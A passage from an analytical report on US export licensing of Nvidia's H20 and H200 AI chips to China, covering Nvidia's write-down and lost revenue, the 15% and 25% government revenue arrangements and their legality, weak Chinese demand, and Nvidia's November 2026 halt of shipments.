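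Much of the disagreement is about how fast Huawei can expand. If it already sells every chip it can make, blocking the H20 leaves Chinese companies with less computing power and adds little to Huawei's sales in the short run. Over several years, Nvidia's lost sales could matter more, because assured demand would make it easier for Huawei to pay for new factories and software. The supporters' figures are mostly about 2025, and Huang's show how much Nvidia stood to lose but not how soon Huawei could replace it. Nvidia also had an obvious commercial interest in the outcome.

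The Institute for Progress also argued that Nvidia could not make enough chips for all its customers, so stopping the H20 would free manufacturing capacity for American buyers. That argument could apply only to future production. Nvidia already had a large stock of H20s and had committed to buying more parts.

### What the requirement cost Nvidia

Six figures are in circulation, and they measure different things. Most of them appear in the results that Nvidia (2025) published on 28 May.

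| Amount | What it is | Quarter ending |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about $5.5 billion | April estimate of the charge | 27 April 2025 |
| $4.5 billion | Actual charge | 27 April 2025 |
| $4.6 billion | H20 sales before the requirement | 27 April 2025 |
| $2.5 billion | H20 sales that Nvidia could not ship | 27 April 2025 |
| About $8.0 billion | H20 sales missing from the forecast | 27 July 2025 |
| $180 million | Part of the charge later reversed | 27 July 2025 |

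The charge covered excess H20 inventory, which Nvidia had to write down because it no longer expected to sell it, and commitments to buy supplies it would no longer need. Colette Kress told investors that the government had allowed no grace period for selling the stock, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Crushes Earnings On Huge Data Center And Gaming Demand*.

The final amount, $4.538 billion, was about $1 billion below the April estimate because Nvidia could reuse some of the materials. It still reduced the company's adjusted gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, from 71.3% to 61.0%.

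Nvidia did earn the $4.6 billion in H20 sales, but that figure may overstate normal demand because, as Nellis reported, customers were stockpiling the chips before the restrictions arrived. The similar amounts are easy to mix up. CRN's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Decries US Export Curbs* gives H20 sales as $4.5 billion, which is the size of the charge. China's 12.5% share of Nvidia's total revenue that quarter also came to $5.5 billion, but it is unrelated to the April estimate of the same amount.

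The licence requirement also lost Nvidia revenue. In the quarter to April, Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s and was unable to ship another $2.5 billion, so without the requirement it would have sold about $7.1 billion. It forecast total revenue of $45 billion for the following quarter and said the figure would have been about $8 billion higher with the H20. Together these amounts imply expected H20 sales of about $15 billion over six months, which makes the reported $16 billion of Chinese orders look credible.

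Adding the charge to the lost revenue would inflate the total, because the lost revenue presumably includes expected sales of some of the chips that Nvidia wrote down. The sum would count those chips twice, once at cost and once at their selling price.

In the quarter to July 2025, Nvidia sold about $650 million of H20s to a customer outside China, a sale the new requirement did not cover. It had written down those chips in the spring, so it reversed $180 million of the charge, about 4% of the total. Kress had said in May that the H20 had no market outside China. That was slightly too pessimistic, but the sale was less than a tenth of what Nvidia had expected to sell in China that quarter.

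## What the 15% arrangement delivered, and where sales stand now

In July 2025 the US government agreed to let Nvidia sell the H20 in China again. The promise of licences, the licences themselves, the deliveries and any payment to the government were separate steps, though news reports often treated them as a single event.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 14 July 2025 | Nvidia announces that the government has promised to grant licences |
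| About 8 August 2025 | BIS starts issuing licences |
| 11 August 2025 | President Trump confirms that the government will take 15% of the revenue |
| 27 August 2025 | Nvidia reports that it has shipped nothing under the licences |
| November 2025 | Nvidia puts licensed H20 sales so far at about $50 million |
| February 2026 | Nvidia puts them at about $60 million |

The licence requirement of April 2025 stayed in force, although Becher wrote in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* that the administration had "quietly reversed its policy". Nvidia still had to apply for licences, and more than three weeks passed before BIS issued any.

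The Financial Times reported the revenue share on 10 August. Trump confirmed it the next day, saying he had asked for 20% and Jensen Huang had bargained him down to 15%. AMD accepted the same terms for its MI308 chip.

Nvidia said in its quarterly filing of 27 August that US officials had said they expected the government to receive 15% or more of the revenue from licensed H20 sales, but that the government had published no regulation codifying this. Nvidia warned that such a request could expose it to litigation and raise its costs.

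Colette Kress told investors the same day that some Chinese customers now had licences. She said Nvidia could ship $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s in the quarter to October 2025 if geopolitical issues eased, but the company left those sales out of its forecast.

Those sales did not happen. Game Industry Library's (2025) summary of Nvidia's next quarterly filing reports about $50 million of H20 revenue under the licences. Nvidia's data-centre revenue for that quarter was $51 billion, according to its *NVDA Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), so the licensed H20s brought in about 0.1% as much. Nvidia's *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*, part of its annual report for fiscal 2026 (the year to 25 January 2026), puts the final total at about $60 million.

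### What $60 million bought

Reuters reported a price of $12,000 to $15,000 per H20 when Nvidia began taking pre-orders in early 2024. The table uses the lower price, which gives the largest number of chips, and compares actual sales with the range Kress had thought possible for a single quarter.

| | Actual licensed sales | Low end of Kress's range | High end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $60 million | $2 billion | $5 billion |
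| H20s at $12,000 each | 5,000 | 167,000 | 417,000 |
| H100s with the same peak computing speed | 750 | 25,000 | 62,000 |
| 15% of revenue | $9 million | $300 million | $750 million |

The 5,000 chips have about as much total memory bandwidth as 6,000 H100s. If a single buyer put them all in one cluster, they would be just enough for one supercomputer by the House committee's count.

Even so, they are a tiny fraction of the roughly 1.3 million chips that Chinese customers would have bought through their early 2025 orders, and Nvidia earned more than ten times as much from its one H20 sale outside China.

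### Was the 15% share legal, and did Nvidia pay it?

Critics raised two legal objections to the arrangement. The first is based on the Export Clause of the US Constitution: "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." The second is based on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives BIS its licensing powers and forbids charging a fee for submitting, processing or considering a licence application.

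The Supreme Court has applied the Export Clause strictly. In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), it struck down a harbour charge on exports because the charge was based on the value of the cargo. A user fee would have to match the harbour services the exporter used. A 15% share of revenue has the same problem, since a licence for $1 billion of chips does not cost the government a thousand times as much to process as a licence for $1 million.

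The administration never gave a full public legal defence of the arrangement. Trump presented the 15% share as a deal made for the country and called the H20 "obsolete". The day after Trump confirmed the arrangement, White House press secretary Karoline Leavitt said the Commerce Department was still working out its legality and mechanics.

The government could argue that the payment was voluntary because Nvidia had agreed to it, but that defence is weak if Nvidia could not get licences any other way. A better argument is that the H20 is made in Taiwan, so chips shipped directly from there to China may not count as exports "from any State". That might answer the constitutional objection, but it does not address the ban on licence fees.

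A court challenge was unlikely because Nvidia and AMD, the companies best placed to sue, had more to gain from licences than from winning. The 15% was also unlikely to put Nvidia off selling. The company had already written down its stock of H20s, so almost everything it kept from a sale would have been profit.

There is no public evidence that the government codified the 15% share or that Nvidia paid it. Nvidia's annual report for fiscal 2026 gives the revenue from licensed H20 sales without mentioning a payment. Its report for the quarter to 26 July 2026 discusses the H20 licences and describes a tariff on the H200 in detail, but does not mention the 15% share. If Nvidia paid 15% on everything it sold under the licences, the government received about $9 million.

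### Why China bought so few

In its July 2026 report, Nvidia wrote that it was "unable to sell our H20 inventory" and blamed restrictions by the Chinese government. Taken literally, that conflicts with the $60 million in H20 sales in its annual report, but sales that small would have barely reduced an inventory worth billions.

China's objections began before the first licences. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security flaws in the H20. Members of the US Congress had proposed making chipmakers add features such as location tracking. Nvidia says that China's public questions followed those proposals and discouraged customers from buying. Nvidia denied that the H20 had any built-in vulnerabilities, and the regulator published no proof of one. The proposals in Congress were not evidence of flaws in chips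 that Nvidia had already made.

In mid-August Bloomberg reported that Chinese authorities had urged companies to avoid the H20, particularly for government work. A remark by Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, may have hardened the authorities' position. He had said in July that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology, and the Financial Times reported that senior Chinese officials had taken offence.

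About a week after the Bloomberg report, The Information and Reuters reported that Nvidia had told suppliers to suspend work on the H20. The suspension probably resulted from weak demand rather than causing the low sales, because Nvidia still had plenty of finished chips and parts.

Competition may also have contributed to the drop, but government pressure better explains its size. On the November 2025 earnings call, Kress said large orders had not come because of geopolitical issues and an increasingly competitive Chinese market. But the same customers had ordered billions of dollars' worth of H20s only months earlier, and Chinese rivals are unlikely to have replaced nearly all of that demand so quickly.

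China had approved Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox, a networking company, on conditions. On 15 September 2025, China's antitrust regulator published a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken those conditions by discriminating against Chinese customers. According to Nvidia, the alleged discrimination was its compliance with US export controls, which required it to offer China degraded products. The H20 was designed to comply with those controls.

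The other measure is an official plan that endorses efficiency standards for chips in new and renovated Chinese data centres. Nvidia says the standards cover computing performance per watt and per unit of memory bandwidth, and warns that China could use them to exclude its products. The H20 does badly on both, delivering 0.37 dense BF16 TFLOPS per watt at maximum power, compared with 1.41 for the H100. Its ratio of computing speed to memory bandwidth is about an eighth of the H100's. A strict minimum for either ratio would therefore penalise the H20 for the low computing speed that made it exportable.

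### The H200 takes the H20's place

In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, with 25% of the proceeds going to the United States, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). This was a much larger concession than the H20 licences, because the H200's peak computing speed is 6.7 times the H20's.

In January 2026, BIS changed its rules to review applications for the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips case by case. The conditions included independent testing in the United States and compliance procedures at the Chinese buyer, such as customer screening, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026).

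The testing requirement also gave the government a way to collect its 25%. The chips come from Taiwan and must be inspected in the United States before they go to China, so Nvidia pays a 25% tariff when it imports them. This looks like a way around the objections to the H20 arrangement, because the Constitution allows import duties and a tariff is not a licence fee. A critic could still call it an export tax, since it falls on chips that are imported only to be re-exported. Nvidia says it has been unable to pass any of the tariff on to customers.

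| | H20 | H200 |
|---|---|---|
| First licences | August 2025 | February 2026 |
| Government's cut | 15% of revenue, with no known regulation | 25% import tariff |
| Charge for excess stock and purchase commitments | $4.5 billion | $0.4 billion |
| Known licensed sales | About $60 million in all | Most or all of $2.4 billion in the quarter to 25 October 2026, and less than $0.9 billion in the quarter before |

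### Approvals, stockpiles and sales

The largest reported figures are for approvals. In November 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee released records showing that the Commerce Department had approved 879,868 of the 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips requested for Chinese companies. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). Almost 580,000 of the approved chips were Nvidia's, according to a Washington Post story quoted in Political Wire's *Officials Approved Sale of 580,000 Nvidia Chips to China* (2026).

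These figures count approvals, not deliveries, and the records listed the chips as "approved, not shipped" on 11 May 2026. Chris McGuire, a former US official, said that companies the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies had received over 30% of the AI chips sent to China. That percentage also seems to describe approvals, since the four such companies Inquisitr names (Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD) were approved for a combined 272,000 chips, or 31% of the total.

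Lawmakers also questioned how carefully officials had checked the buyers. Every application from Nvidia and AMD rated the risk of diversion as low, according to the committee. Its chairman, Brian Mast, said two companies named in Nvidia's applications were fake and probably fronts for smuggling. Nvidia replied that its limited H200 shipments were legal and that BIS had authorised them. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the investment firm Bernstein, thought the approval of about one chip in four suggested that officials had really reviewed the applications.

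Once again, China limited what Nvidia could sell. Nvidia reported that by July 2026 it had shipped only a fraction of what its licences allowed. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) cites a November Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. Several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s. One such batch has about 13 times the combined peak computing speed of all the H20s sold under licence.

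The Hong Kong estimate of 600,000 chips is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia's licensed sales over the two quarters to October came to less than $3.3 billion, which would be under $5,500 per chip. That is less than half the price of an H20, and an H200 should cost far more. Either the estimate is too high or Nvidia had not recorded most of those chips as sales.

Kress described the $2.4 billion for the quarter to 25 October 2026 as coming from licensed Hopper data-centre products, a category that could include the H20. The H200 probably accounts for nearly all of it, since Nvidia had said only months earlier that it could not sell its H20 stock. Nvidia has not published a breakdown, so none of the $2.4 billion should be counted as H20 revenue. It was about 2% of the $107.6 billion of data-centre revenue Nvidia reported for the quarter.

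Nvidia's results also include a much larger figure for China. Inquisitr reports that customers in China and Hong Kong accounted for about 9.5% of total revenue that quarter, which works out at about $11 billion. But Nvidia assigns revenue to the country where the direct customer has its headquarters, and the goods may go elsewhere. The figure also includes products such as gaming chips, so it does not measure sales of AI chips to Chinese data centres.

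### The halt in November 2026

On 17 November 2026 Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that the company was "no longer shipping licenced Hopper data centre products to China". Kress did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent, AsiaOne notes. China's import limits are one likely reason. Pressure in Washington was also growing. The day before Kress's statement, the Commerce Department had issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from leasing Nvidia computing power in other countries. Huang, who had resigned in November and was soon reinstated, faced questions about chip smuggling from the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, ABC News reported.

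The halt, as worded, covers the H20 as well as the H200, because both are Hopper chips. Nvidia's forecast for the quarter to January 2027 assumes no data-centre computing revenue from China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). The company therefore expects to sell no H20s there, even with a licence.
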